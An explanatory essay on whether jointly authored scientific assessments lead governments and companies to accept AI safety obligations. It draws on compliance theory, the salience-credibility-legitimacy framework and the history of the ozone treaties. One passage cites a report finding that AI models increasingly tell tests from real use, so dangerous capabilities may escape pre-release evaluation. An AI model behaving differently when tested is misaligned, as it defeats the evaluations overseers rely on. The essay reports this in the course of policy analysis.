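# Do jointly authored scientific assessments make states and firms accept AI safety obligations?

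## What is a scientific assessment, and how could it lead to compliance with a rule?

A scientific assessment is an organised public effort to gather and judge what researchers already know about a problem, in a form that decision-makers can use. Governments have relied on assessments for environmental problems since the 1980s, and in 2023 they began to commission them for artificial intelligence (AI). The hope is that states and companies will agree on rules more easily if they share an account of the danger. This is hard to check, because an assessment can change what people think without changing what they sign, and a government can sign a rule and then do only what it had already planned.

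The older cases are environmental. The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which states limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization set up, assesses research on climate change for governments.

There are two main efforts to assess AI scientifically. The *International AI Safety Report* is an expert review of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition, under a mandate that goes back to a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Its remit is broader and includes matters such as human rights and fairness.

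### What counts as an assessment

The most useful definition of a scientific assessment comes from research on the environment. In *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) define an assessment as a formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and make it public in a form meant to be useful for decisions. "Formal" means that an outsider can tell who took part, what they produced and who issued it. "Selected" means that no assessment covers everything, and that some include new research while others only review what exists. The decision makers can be in companies, laboratories and civil society as well as in government.

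A single study, however good, is therefore not an assessment, because it reports one result that nobody has yet weighed against the rest of the evidence. Private advice to a minister is not an assessment either, because an assessment is meant to give all parties to a negotiation a shared account, and the other parties cannot read the advice.

A safety test differs from an assessment in that it tells a developer about one particular model before release, and the developer may act on the result at once. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The assessment recorded this afterwards, which makes it harder to credit expert reports with the companies' caution.

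A *risk regime* is the set of rules, institutions and procedures by which states or firms jointly manage a danger. *Acceptance* means agreeing to be bound, whether by treaty, law, signature or public commitment. *Compliance* is behaviour that matches an obligation that a party has already accepted or that someone with authority has imposed on it. The legal scholar Benedict Kingsbury objects that "compliance" has no meaning apart from some prior theory of law. His objection matters in hard cases, but the plain definition is good enough for judging whether a company filed a required document.

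Complying with a rule also doesn't always solve the problem the rule is meant to address. Chayes and Chayes (1993) point out in *On Compliance* that members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high.

### From a finding to changed behaviour

An assessment leads to compliance, if at all, through a series of separate decisions by different people. One finding in the 2026 AI report can serve as an example. Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

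A government or company must first *believe the finding*. International relations scholars have often doubted that governments would. Clark and colleagues summarise the view that states treat information from other states as attempted manipulation. Pooling expertise across countries is partly a response to that suspicion.

The party must then *agree that the finding calls for action*. A minister can accept that tests are unreliable but conclude that the country needs more research, or that the problem is the companies' responsibility.

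Next, negotiators or legislators must *base a rule on the finding*, for example a duty to let outsiders test a model. No single party controls this step, so a government that wants such a rule may not find a majority for it.

After that the party must *accept the rule*, and finally it must *comply*.

If, for illustration, each step has a 0.7 chance of happening once the previous step has happened, the chance that an assessment leads to compliance falls quickly as the number of steps grows.

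| Step | Invented chance, given the step before | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The party believes the finding | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| The party agrees that it calls for action | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Negotiators or legislators write a rule on it | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| The party accepts the rule | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| The party complies | 0.7 | 0.17 |

Each step is more likely than not to succeed, but the whole chain still fails about five times in six. If a much better report raised the chance of belief from 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of reaching compliance by this route would rise from about 0.17 to about 0.22. A survey of officials would show a large rise in belief, but the change in behaviour would be hard to detect.

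A single unlikely step keeps the overall chance of compliance low, even when the other steps are likely. If acceptance has a chance of 0.1 and the other four steps have a chance of 0.9 each, the overall chance is about 0.066, and making belief certain raises it only to about 0.073. The real chances are unknown, and nothing suggests that they are equal. So the fact that officials read a report, praised it or learned from it is very weak evidence that anyone will keep a rule.

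The chain is also a simplification. A company may think a rule groundless but comply because a large market demands it. The assessment did not then produce compliance through the company's beliefs, though it may have done so through the beliefs of whoever wrote the rule. The steps can also overlap. Clark and colleagues found that in almost every case they studied, influence came from the long process of argument among scientists, officials and other interested parties around the written report, rather than from the report itself. An official who has spent two years in that process may come to believe the finding and to want a rule at about the same time.

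They also found that influence varies between audiences, and that an assessment seems to need users who judge it relevant, scientifically sound and fairly produced, though even all three judgements together are not enough. The chain therefore has to be followed separately for each party. A finding may persuade a dozen governments but fail at the first step with the government that hosts the companies.

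### Why high compliance can mislead

Even full compliance with a rule may not show that the rule works. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly choose treaties that require only modest departures from what they would have done without one. If so, high compliance mainly reflects which treaties states choose to make, and is only weak evidence that treaties change what states do.

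Their analogy is a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching do harm. She goes to concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now have 75 per cent fewer rehearsals, and in a district that made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either place, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But she has not checked whether her own orchestras have switched to easier pieces.

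The difficulty of the piece corresponds to what Downs and his co-authors call the *depth* of an agreement, which is how far it requires a party to depart from what it would have done anyway. For a treaty on pollution, depth is the gap between the pollution that the treaty allows and the pollution that would have occurred without it. Nobody can observe how much pollution would have occurred without the treaty. They suggest estimating it from the situation at signing or from the trend in the years before, and they admit that both methods are crude.

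SALT II, an arms control treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, is a clear example of a shallow agreement. It allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, so either side could comply and still do most of what it had planned.

They also explain why deeper agreements should need stronger enforcement. In their model, two states with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them, and each would gain by cheating while the other keeps its word. As the cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows relative to the benefit of the deal, so the threatened punishment has to last longer. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a threat of only two periods of retaliation, but even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the values they put into the model and matter less than the overall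 pattern. A rule that is easy to keep needs little policing, so compliance with it does not show that states would comply with a demanding rule policed just as lightly.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, documents that set out how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Most such practices are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are beginning to turn some of them into law. If a law requires a company to publish a framework that it already publishes, compliance will be high from the first day, but the depth of the rule will be close to zero. The law would still have some value, because a company can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient. If the company wanted to do so, the law would then require a real departure from what it would otherwise do.

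A later article, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998), reports a correlation of 0.74 between depth and the extent of enforcement in a set of multilateral environmental agreements. This fits the depth argument well but does not establish causation, since negotiators who already take a problem seriously may write both stricter limits and stricter penalties. The arms treaties from around the end of the Cold War are harder to explain, because they were deep but had no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues have to argue that these treaties look deeper than they were, because the Soviet system that supplies the comparison was disappearing. That is plausible, but it depends heavily on a guess about what would have happened without the treaties.

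The opposing view is called the managerial school, and its main statement is an article by Chayes and Chayes, published three years before the attack on it. They think states generally tend to comply because officials lack the time to reweigh the advantages and disadvantages of every obligation, bureaucracies follow rules by habit, and governments feel bound by what they have signed. They attribute most failures to comply to ambiguous texts, a lack of capacity and changed circumstances, and they recommend help and discussion as the remedy. In their 1995 book, *The New Sovereignty*, they add that sanctions are too costly and too hard to organise to be a reliable tool.

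Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that the propensity to comply is an assumption that nobody can verify with statistics. They ask how one should score Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The assumption alone would be a weak answer to the orchestra story, but their account of negotiation is a better one. They argue that governments explore what they want over years of preparation, and sometimes revise it, rather than arriving with fixed interests and looking for a treaty to match. A loose first agreement may therefore be the start of more serious attention to the problem.

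If this is right, measuring a treaty's depth at signing can hide the effect that an assessment is supposed to have. For example, a government might plan to let emissions of a pollutant grow, read an assessment, change its plans, and three years later sign a treaty that codifies the new plans. The treaty would look shallow at signing because the government already planned to do what it requires, even though those plans had changed a lot since before the assessment. The assessment may have caused some of that change even if the treaty caused none.

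Downs and colleagues grant that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation and compliance than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined, but they object that nobody knows how to bring about such changes on purpose. A scientific assessment is an attempt to bring about such a change through ideas. On their account, an assessment should be able to secure compliance with shallow rules by itself, but it should be much less able to do so with deep ones unless it changes what the parties want or someone adds enforcement.

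### Three questions for any claimed effect

Governments and companies change their positions for many reasons, and an assessment usually appears when a problem is already getting attention. Clark and colleagues treat this as the central difficulty in measuring influence, because beliefs, strategies and institutions are always changing and the researcher has to separate the changes an assessment caused from the rest. A claim that an assessment led a party to accept a rule should hold up against the following questions.

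1. **Does the rule cite or use the finding?** A citation in a preamble is weak evidence, since drafters cite reports for decoration. A definition, threshold or list of risks taken over from the assessment is much stronger.
2. **Did the party's position move after the report?** This needs a record of the position from before. A government that already wanted the rule may have found the report handy, but the report did not persuade it.
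3. **Could something else explain the move?** An accident, an election, a cheaper technology or pressure from a trading partner may have been enough.

In practice, the last question most often weakens the case for crediting an assessment. For instance, assessments of acid rain gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe over time, but Stacy VanDeveer, whose case study Clark and colleagues summarise, attributes this largely to changes in the wider political context rather than to improvements in the assessments.

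A hypothetical case shows how a report can seem to have changed a government's position while the cause remains uncertain. In January, a government opposes compulsory outside testing of AI models. In March, an expert report finds that developers' own tests miss dangerous capabilities. In June, an AI system shuts down a hospital network. In October, the government backs a law that requires outside testing and takes its list of capabilities from the report. The law uses the report's finding, but the accident alone might have been enough to change the government's position. Ministry papers from April that already propose the law would strengthen the case that the report had an effect. So would a comparison with a similar government that saw the same accident, ignored the report and passed no law.

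A claim about compliance also needs evidence of what the party would have done without the rule. A developer that began inviting outside testers the year before this law would comply fully, but its record would not show whether the law or the report had any effect.

The questions are strict and will miss some real effects. Assessments can work slowly and indirectly, by changing which problems officials discuss or who takes part in the discussion, and this influence may leave no citation and no change of position that can be dated. A claim that fails these tests is therefore unproven but may still be true.

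## What do salience, credibility and legitimacy mean, and how do they conflict?

The idea that users must judge an assessment relevant, sound and fair comes from the Global Environmental Assessment project, a research programme based at Harvard University. By early 2001 its members had spent about five years studying more than a dozen assessment processes, on problems such as climate change, ozone depletion, air pollution and chemicals, and had written over 30 papers. Three books followed: Jasanoff and Martello (2004), Farrell and Jäger (2005), and a 2006 volume that opens with the chapter in which Clark and colleagues define an assessment.

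### From the report to the process

Clark and colleagues recall starting with a simpler theory. They expected a report's content, and the links between its writers and users, to explain most of the variation in influence. Policymakers cannot check scientific claims for themselves, so the team wanted to know how institutions make assessments believable. They also asked whether scientists should work closely with negotiators or keep their distance.

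The team changed its plan after a review halfway through the research. Its members concluded that they should study the whole process of argument around a report, and that getting the science right was only one condition for influence.

*Designing effective assessments* (Eckley, 2001) describes how the project team arrived at the other conditions. It reports on a workshop in Copenhagen where about 30 scholars and practitioners discussed the project's findings. The team could not find one definition of an "effective" assessment, because a result that suits one user may be useless to another. They found it much easier to name assessments that had failed and ask why. Users had found them technically weak, irrelevant or unfair. The opposites of these complaints became credibility, salience and legitimacy.

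This was a sensible way to get ideas, but it provides only weak confirmation, because someone who finds unfairness in the failures still needs to know how often the successes were unfair too.

### What the three words mean

The fullest definitions are those of Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*.

*Salience* is the relevance of information to a user's choices. A farmer needs to know how much rain to expect, when it will come, and which crops survive a drought. Accurate information can lack salience because it arrives too early or too late, or because it describes a whole region when the user manages one river.

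*Credibility* is a user's judgement that information is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Users who cannot evaluate the science judge it by signs such as whether respected experts took part, whether the organisation has been right before, and whether scientists or interest groups seem to have controlled the result. Credibility can grow or shrink as predictions turn out right or wrong. It is also hard to establish when scientists disagree, because anyone who dislikes the conclusion will point to the disagreement.

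*Legitimacy* is a user's judgement that the process was unbiased and fair, and that it took account of the user's own values, concerns and circumstances. People judge this by who took part, who did not, and how the organisers chose. The word applies here only to the assessment, not to rules based on it. A government can think a report fair but the resulting rule unfair.

Salience, credibility and legitimacy are judgements, so different readers can rate the same report differently. Cash and colleagues give the example of a state geological survey's study of an underground water reserve. State officials find the study credible because the survey employs the best geologists in the state and other scientists have reviewed the work. Local landowners doubt it because they think the geologists do not understand conditions on their land. Governments can likewise disagree about whether the same report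 is legitimate.

Eckley reports that close planning with the European Commission made the European Environment Agency's 1999 survey of Europe's environment salient to the Commission but had unforeseen effects on how the member states received it.

Cash and colleagues note that people are more inclined to find information salient, credible or legitimate when others already do. A few early endorsements or refusals may therefore matter a good deal.

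### Why each one becomes necessary

Cash and colleagues justify the three attributes with simple situations they call caricatures. These don't specify a subject, so the example here is a decision about whether to require outside tests of AI models.

A scientist might study how models store facts, an interesting problem in her field, while a minister has to decide by June whether companies' own tests are good enough. Unless they talk, the scientist will probably answer a question the minister does not have, and her advice will fail for lack of salience, however good the research is.

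A second scientist might also address the minister's question but disagree with the first. One says that company tests miss dangerous capabilities, and the other says that they catch nearly all of them. The minister cannot act on both claims and must decide whom to believe. Since the claims are equally relevant, the more credible scientist should have more influence.

Finally, there is a second minister, from a country with no AI companies. He agrees that the question matters and doesn't doubt the experts' competence. But the first government chose all the experts, and none of them asked whether strict testing rules would keep useful models out of his country. He can reject the advice as unfair without disputing any of its findings.

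Real cases don't always follow this sequence, and a minister might question the fairness of even a single adviser. Still, the sequence helps explain why an international assessment is harder to design than a national one. A scientific academy advising its own government has one main audience, whereas an international panel has dozens, some of them rivals.

### The threshold claim

Cash and colleagues argue that an assessment needs enough salience, credibility and legitimacy with several audiences at the same time. Too little of one can make the assessment ineffective, however much it has of the others.

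For example, if an assessment needed a score of at least 5 out of 10 for each attribute, one that scored 6 for salience, credibility and legitimacy would pass. One that scored 9 for salience, 9 for credibility and 2 for legitimacy would fail, even though its average would be higher (6.7 rather than 6). Raising its credibility to 10 would not help, because its legitimacy would still be below the minimum.

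When there are two audiences, a change that raises legitimacy with one can lower credibility with both. In the next table, an expert panel satisfies government A, but government B thinks it unfair. The organisers then add experts whom B has nominated. B now sees the panel as more legitimate, but both governments suspect that some members were chosen for their nationality, so both find it less credible.

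| Audience and design | Salience | Credibility | Legitimacy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government A, original panel | 7 | 8 | 7 | Passes |
| Government B, original panel | 7 | 8 | 3 | Fails |
| Government A, enlarged panel | 7 | 6 | 7 | Passes |
| Government B, enlarged panel | 7 | 6 | 6 | Passes |

The enlarged panel is the better design because it now has a chance of persuading both governments, even though the average of the six scores falls from 6.7 to 6.5.

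Thresholds also differ between problems. Eckley compares climate negotiations with those on European air pollution. On air pollution, government scientists, often from regulatory agencies, were credible enough for decisions to go ahead. Climate change was far more contested, and she thinks a similar arrangement would have lacked credibility there. But the IPCC's elaborate review would have been too cumbersome for European air pollution and stirred up controversy in an area where governments had worked together for over 20 years.

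Cash and colleagues say that thresholds exist and can change over time, without saying where any of them lies. That caution is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to refute. If an assessment seems to do well on all three attributes but has no influence, a defender can always say that one threshold was higher than it looked. A fair test would have to score the assessment and set the thresholds before anyone knew the outcome.

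### How the three conflict, and when they help each other

The Global Biodiversity Assessment is the project's usual example of a failure of salience. It was meant mainly for the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, but they had little interest in the kinds of questions the assessors asked and largely ignored the answers. The early IPCC had a different weakness, since participants from developing countries questioned its fairness.

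The natural way to make an assessment more salient is to let its users help choose the questions, but readers may then suspect that politicians shaped the answers too. Cash and colleagues describe how efforts to increase salience, credibility or legitimacy can strengthen or weaken the other two.

| Effort to raise | How it can do harm | How it can help |
|---|---|---|
| Salience, by involving decision makers | Science looks tainted by politics; some users object to who else has a seat | Local knowledge improves the science; more people feel that the process is theirs |
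| Credibility, by protecting scientists from politics or adding expertise | Isolated scientists lose touch with users' questions; excluded groups think the process unfair | New disciplines ask new questions; experts from excluded groups make the process fairer |
| Legitimacy, by including more groups | The focus moves away from what some users need; science looks tainted by politics | More decision makers take part; different kinds of knowledge improve the result |

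Plant breeding shows such a conflict. Scientists in conventional programmes kept farmers out of their trials because they feared losing control over experimental conditions. Excluding farmers protected the scientists' credibility with other scientists. But the crops often did not suit local soils or lacked the taste and storage qualities farmers wanted, and farmers had no reason to think that anyone had considered their needs. When Cash and colleagues wrote, an international maize and wheat centre had begun testing ways to share the work between farmers and breeders, but it was too early to know the results.

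Salience, credibility and legitimacy can also rise together, as they did in El Niño forecasting in the Pacific. El Niño is a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean that disrupts rainfall across much of the world. An El Niño forecast centre set up in 1994 worked with water managers, farmers and emergency officials on Hawaii, Guam and other islands. The officials supplied local rainfall and river data and explained what they needed to know. Their data made the forecasts more accurate for each island, and taking part made them more willing to trust the process. All three attributes rose because the users had knowledge that the scientists lacked. It is less clear that this would happen in an assessment where governments mainly bring preferences rather than knowledge.

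Varying who takes part at each stage of an assessment can ease some of these conflicts. Eckley suggests that the start and end call for different techniques from the middle. Users who help plan an assessment are more likely to find its questions relevant and its process fair. At the end, they can help again by putting their own questions to the authors or running the models themselves. For example, regional groups helped set the agenda for a national climate assessment in the United States, and a more select group of experts then did the analysis.

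The amount of participation matters as well as its timing. Eckley reports that users found an assessment salient only after contributing substantively to it, not just listening. Legitimacy required less participation. In several cases a government seemed satisfied if one of its scientists was listed as an author or attended a meeting, even if that person changed nothing in the text. International sponsorship can also add legitimacy, as it did for the early ozone assessments, even though their authors came mainly from the United States and the United Kingdom.

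A government may consider a report fair and still not find it useful. A long list of participating countries is therefore weak evidence of an assessment's prospects. It would be better to know what those countries' experts asked for and whether the report provides it.

### Boundary organisations

A *boundary organisation* works between scientists and decision makers and takes responsibility for managing their relationship. Cash and colleagues observe that both sides want some separation, because scientists need to protect the credibility of their work and politicians need to protect their claim to represent the public. A good boundary organisation is therefore selective about what it passes between them. For example, it gives scientists the decision makers' questions but doesn't pass on their wish for a particular answer.

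Their best example comes from south-west Nebraska, where farmers have been depleting the High Plains Aquifer, a large underground water reserve. In a collaboration that began in the 1970s, a local water district and a county farming adviser organised the building of computer models of the aquifer. Farmers and state officials said what they wanted to find out, such as what would happen to the water level if the district capped pumping or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal and university scientists built the models and submitted them to peer review, and district technicians measured the wells.

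The intermediaries answered to both sides. The manager of the water district worked for a locally elected board but had to follow state regulations, and the farming adviser answered to a county committee and a university department. Neither could safely serve one side alone. Cash and colleagues think this double accountability is an important source of legitimacy. They also stress translation, since a forecast expressed as a probability may mean little to a farmer until someone explains it.

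For comparison, they describe several Texas water districts whose managers realised in the late 1990s that they needed to regulate pumping. The managers had weak links with university and government scientists and lacked models that could convince local people that regulation was worthwhile or show which rules would work. Other researchers found that farmers in southern Africa, where no local body connected forecasters with their users, received El Niño forecasts late and did not know how to interpret them.

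The comparisons fit the argument but leave other explanations open. Nebraska and Texas differ in more than the presence of an intermediary. So do the Pacific islands and southern Africa, and farmers in southern Africa may also have lacked the means to act on a forecast. The main success in Nebraska was a set of models that people trusted and used, but this doesn't establish that farmers pumped less water than they would have without them.

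### Can anyone tell the three apart?

Salience, credibility and legitimacy are easier to define than to measure separately. Cash and colleagues give the example of the cod fisheries off Newfoundland and Labrador. Before the fisheries collapsed, official estimates of the stock used catch data from the offshore fleet, which suggested that the stock was healthy. Inshore fishermen were catching fewer fish, but the scientists had no comparable way to include what the fishermen saw.

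The inshore fishermen could question the estimate's credibility by saying that it was wrong because it left out important evidence. They could also question the legitimacy of the process by saying that it was unfair because it drew only on their competitors' views. Cash and colleagues treat legitimacy as a primary concern but accept that inshore advocates also questioned credibility. Another researcher could plausibly code the same complaint as one about credibility.

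A related problem is that, in the table of trade-offs, an effort to raise any one attribute can raise or lower each of the others, and the framework gives no way to predict which. Almost any outcome is therefore consistent with the framework, although it works well as a checklist for an organiser.

Interviews after the event also cannot easily show whether a report's salience, credibility and legitimacy caused its influence or resulted from it. Officials whose government ignored a report may well call it irrelevant and mean only that they did not use it. Officials who built a policy on a report have every reason to call it sound. The problem is worse because people tend to follow other people's judgements, so a report will look more credible if governments already use it.

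Dunn and Laing (2017), in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, argue that these three attributes mostly reflect how scientists see the problem. Drawing on more than 70 interviews with policymakers and experience in the urban water sector, they propose four criteria instead: applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility.

The new list partly overlaps with the original criteria, because the 2002 definition of salience already includes timing and fit with the user's decision. The larger change is that nothing in the new list clearly corresponds to legitimacy. City water managers may seldom need to ask whether a rival government controlled the research, so their priorities may be a poor guide to those of treaty negotiators. Still, the interviews suggest that officials may care more about whether they can find and apply research than about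 the qualities that scholars of assessments emphasise.

Tangney (2017), in *What use is CRELE?*, replied in the same journal. He accepts that the original framework is flawed and ambiguous, but thinks Dunn and Laing repeat some of its ambiguities and overlook others. He also argues that such interviews should not be the only basis for judging a framework, and that the older attributes at least point to appropriate priorities for using evidence in public decisions.

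This is a reasonable defence of the framework as advice. Even if officials prefer short, convenient research, it could still be right to insist that research for public decisions be sound and fair. But the defence gives little help with the factual question of whether governments act on assessments they find fair and refuse to act on those they don't.

Other papers keep the framework and try to extend it. Sarkki, Tinch and colleagues (2015), in *Adding 'iterativity' to the credibility, relevance, legitimacy*, propose a fourth attribute to capture how the exchange between science and policy changes over time. Cash and Belloy (2020), in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World of Knowledge*, ask whether the framework still works under newer pressures, including demands for equity, digital technology and a "post-truth" politics in which people dismiss evidence more readily.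 They conclude that it is still useful, though they call their explorations tentative.

The journal published its reviewers' comments with the article. One reviewer warned that the draft could look like an uncritical confirmation of the authors' own framework, and that it largely left out institutional barriers to using knowledge, such as decisions by people with more power than those who work with the scientists. Cash and Belloy responded by acknowledging criticisms, discussing those barriers and outlining research that might test their hypotheses, such as comparative case studies. Eighteen years after the original definitions were published, one of their authors was still describing how to test some of the main ideas.

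### Propositions about influence

Clark and colleagues acknowledge in the 2006 book that they meant to explore propositions rather than test hypotheses, and that they chose cases to broaden understanding and prepare for later tests. Later writers have sometimes been less careful. Oliver and Pearce, in *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, a report for the British Academy after the Covid-19 pandemic, treat it as established that perceived salience, credibility and legitimacy determine whether policymakers use evidence.

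The cases in the book support different explanations. Liliana Andonova compared how people in Poland and Bulgaria responded to assessments commissioned by the European Union and the World Bank, and she attributed the differences to how the organisers ran each process, from data collection to the final report. This supports the framework. But VanDeveer's acid rain study, from the same part of Europe, gave political change as the main explanation. Both could be right about their own cases. If so, how much good design matters would depend on how much the surrounding politics was changing.

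Clark and colleagues also changed what they meant by influence. At first they looked for changes in the policies and behaviour of governments and other bodies that would not otherwise have happened. That test would have missed slow and indirect effects, so they widened it to include changes in people's aims, beliefs and ways of discussing an issue. The wider definition suits a study of how ideas spread, but under it an assessment can count as influential when officials talk about a problem differently, even if no government has accepted any obligation.

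The framework therefore helps explain mainly whether a party believes a finding and thinks it calls for action. It is much less useful for explaining whether the party will accept a rule, and it includes no theory of compliance. If a government judged a report relevant, sound and fair but refused a treaty because of its cost, that would not count against the framework, which does not treat the three judgements as sufficient. It would count against the framework if governments acted on an assessment they had thought irrelevant, unsound or unfair.

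## Did the ozone assessments lead states and firms to accept controls?

The ozone treaties give a long record of what states and firms do once they believe the science. Governments read a series of assessments, agreed to binding limits, and then tightened them several times. The limits apply mainly to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used for decades in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

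Scientists assessed the idea that CFCs damage the ozone layer for more than ten years before governments agreed to any international limit. Governments agreed to halve CFCs, and three years later they agreed to phase them out.

| Date | Assessment | What states and firms did |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–1984 | Separate national reviews | The United States bans most CFC aerosols (1978), but there are no international limits |
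| March 1985 | | The Vienna Convention promises cooperation and sets no limits |
| 1986 | Joint international report | Treaty negotiations open in December |
| September 1987 | | The Montreal Protocol requires a 50 per cent cut in the main CFCs |
| March 1988 | Ozone Trends Panel | DuPont announces that it will stop making CFCs |
| 1989 | First reports written for the Protocol | In London in 1990, the parties agree to end CFCs by 2000 |
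| 1991 | Second set of reports | In Copenhagen in 1992, richer countries bring the end forward to 1996 |

### Rival national reviews and one joint report

The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed ozone depletion four times between 1976 and 1984. Its estimates of the eventual ozone loss, assuming steady CFC emissions, were about 7 per cent in 1976, 16 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. The estimates changed because chemists were improving their measurements of the reactions involved. British government reviewers used similar models but put more weight on the uncertainties and saw less reason to hurry. Ministers in each country could cite their own country's report to support its policy, and anyone who wanted to wait could point to the changing estimates.

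The World Meteorological Organization and NASA led the joint report, published in 1986, with the UN Environment Programme, the European Commission and several national agencies as co-sponsors. About 150 scientists contributed to its three volumes. They estimated that if CFC emissions stayed at their 1980 level, the world would lose about 9 per cent of its ozone by the second half of the twenty-first century. They also identified other chemicals that could damage the ozone layer, many of them powerful greenhouse gases.

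Parson (2003), in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* and particularly its chapter *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, gives assessments a large part in what followed. In his account, the joint report won the argument through its authority rather than through new discoveries. Scientific claims that had changed few positions when published in journals began to constrain governments once the assessment endorsed them. Most of the leading researchers, from the main countries in the dispute, now supported a single statement. A government that disliked it could no longer easily commission an equally good report with a different conclusion, because the people who would have written that report had already worked on this one. It became much harder to claim that CFC production could keep growing without harm.

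International sponsorship can't be the whole explanation, because no limits followed an earlier international ozone report, from 1981, listed in a World Meteorological Organization chronology (2014). The 1986 report was more comprehensive, but its audience was also more worried. In 1985 British scientists had announced that a large hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes the public fear that resulted.

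Some positions changed after the joint report. In September 1986 the main American industry group, which had opposed international controls, said it would accept a limit on the growth of CFC production. But the larger disagreement between governments remained, even though they had read the same report. The United States wanted to cut CFCs by about 95 per cent over time, while the European Community at first wanted little more than a cap on production.

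### What the Protocol took from the science

The 1987 version of *Article 2*, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, required each party to hold its consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. The cut to 50 per cent would take effect even if the science stayed unclear, unless two-thirds of the voting parties, accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise in light of new assessments.

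The figure of 50 per cent was a compromise between the American and European positions, and no scientist had found it to be the right number. Calculations at the time suggested that emissions would have to fall by about 85 per cent just to stop CFCs from building up in the atmosphere.

The political scientist Karen Litfin emphasizes such gaps in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). She argues that the science did not lead negotiators to a policy, because the same findings could support several. Much of the influence therefore lay with "knowledge brokers", her term for the people who chose how to present the findings. Some worked in government agencies such as the US Environmental Protection Agency.

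One of their choices was to talk about the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere instead of the predicted loss of ozone. The predicted loss came from disputed models and looked small and distant. The amount of chlorine was easier to calculate, and because CFCs last for decades, it would keep rising unless emissions fell steeply. Presenting much the same science this way made deep cuts seem necessary soon. Litfin also thinks the Antarctic ozone hole made negotiators more cautious, even though they had formally set it aside because nobody yet knew its cause.

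Litfin's argument seriously weakens the claim that the joint report produced the Protocol, but does less damage to the narrower claim that the report made it hard to defend having no limits at all. An assessment can discredit one position without showing which of the others is best, and the events of 1986 and 1987 fit that modest effect quite well. Even this effect is hard to isolate, because some members of the US Congress were also threatening to restrict imports from countries that did not control CFCs.

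### DuPont's reversal

When governments signed the Protocol, scientists had not yet explained the Antarctic hole or confirmed reports of a large loss of ozone worldwide. According to Parson, scientists reached initial answers to both questions within the following year, and calls to eliminate CFCs then spread.

The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists convened by NASA, released its main findings on 15 March 1988. The panel reanalysed the satellite and ground records and found that ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent between 1969 and 1986 over a band of the northern hemisphere that includes most of Europe and the United States. It also concluded that chlorine from man-made chemicals was mainly responsible for the Antarctic hole.

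The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three US senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. On 24 March, nine days after the panel reported, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production.

DuPont also had a commercial reason to do this. Many firms could make CFCs, which were cheap, but the substitutes needed research and new plants that few competitors could match. If every country banned CFCs, customers would have to buy something more expensive. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, so the company could afford to lose them.

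This explains why DuPont could accept a phase-out, but not why it did so when it did. The company's market position was much the same on 24 March as on 4 March. Its research on substitutes had also followed the prospect of regulation. DuPont cut the research back in the early 1980s, when controls looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. If selling substitutes had been DuPont's only motive, Heckert would have had little reason to tell senators that deep cuts were unnecessary.

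DuPont's managers may already have been preparing to change course, with the panel giving them a respectable occasion to do so. Internal papers from before 15 March could help to settle this. The public record best supports the view that the findings determined the timing, while the Protocol and the prospect of substitutes made the decision affordable. The case is still some of the best evidence that an assessment changed what a firm would accept, because DuPont had stated its earlier position in writing less than three weeks before.

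### How the treaty ties findings to duties

The Protocol's drafters expected the science to change, so UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6* requires the parties to reassess the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990. The parties convene panels of experts at least a year before each reassessment, and the panels report within a year of being convened.

The parties can then act on the reports under Article 2(9), through a procedure called *adjustment*. The version now in force, which the UNEP Ozone Secretariat also publishes, describes the procedure as follows.

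1. The Secretariat sends the proposed change to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties try to reach consensus.
3. If they cannot, they may vote as a last resort. The change needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries that operate under Article 5 and a majority of the other parties.
4. The decision binds every party, and it normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice of it.

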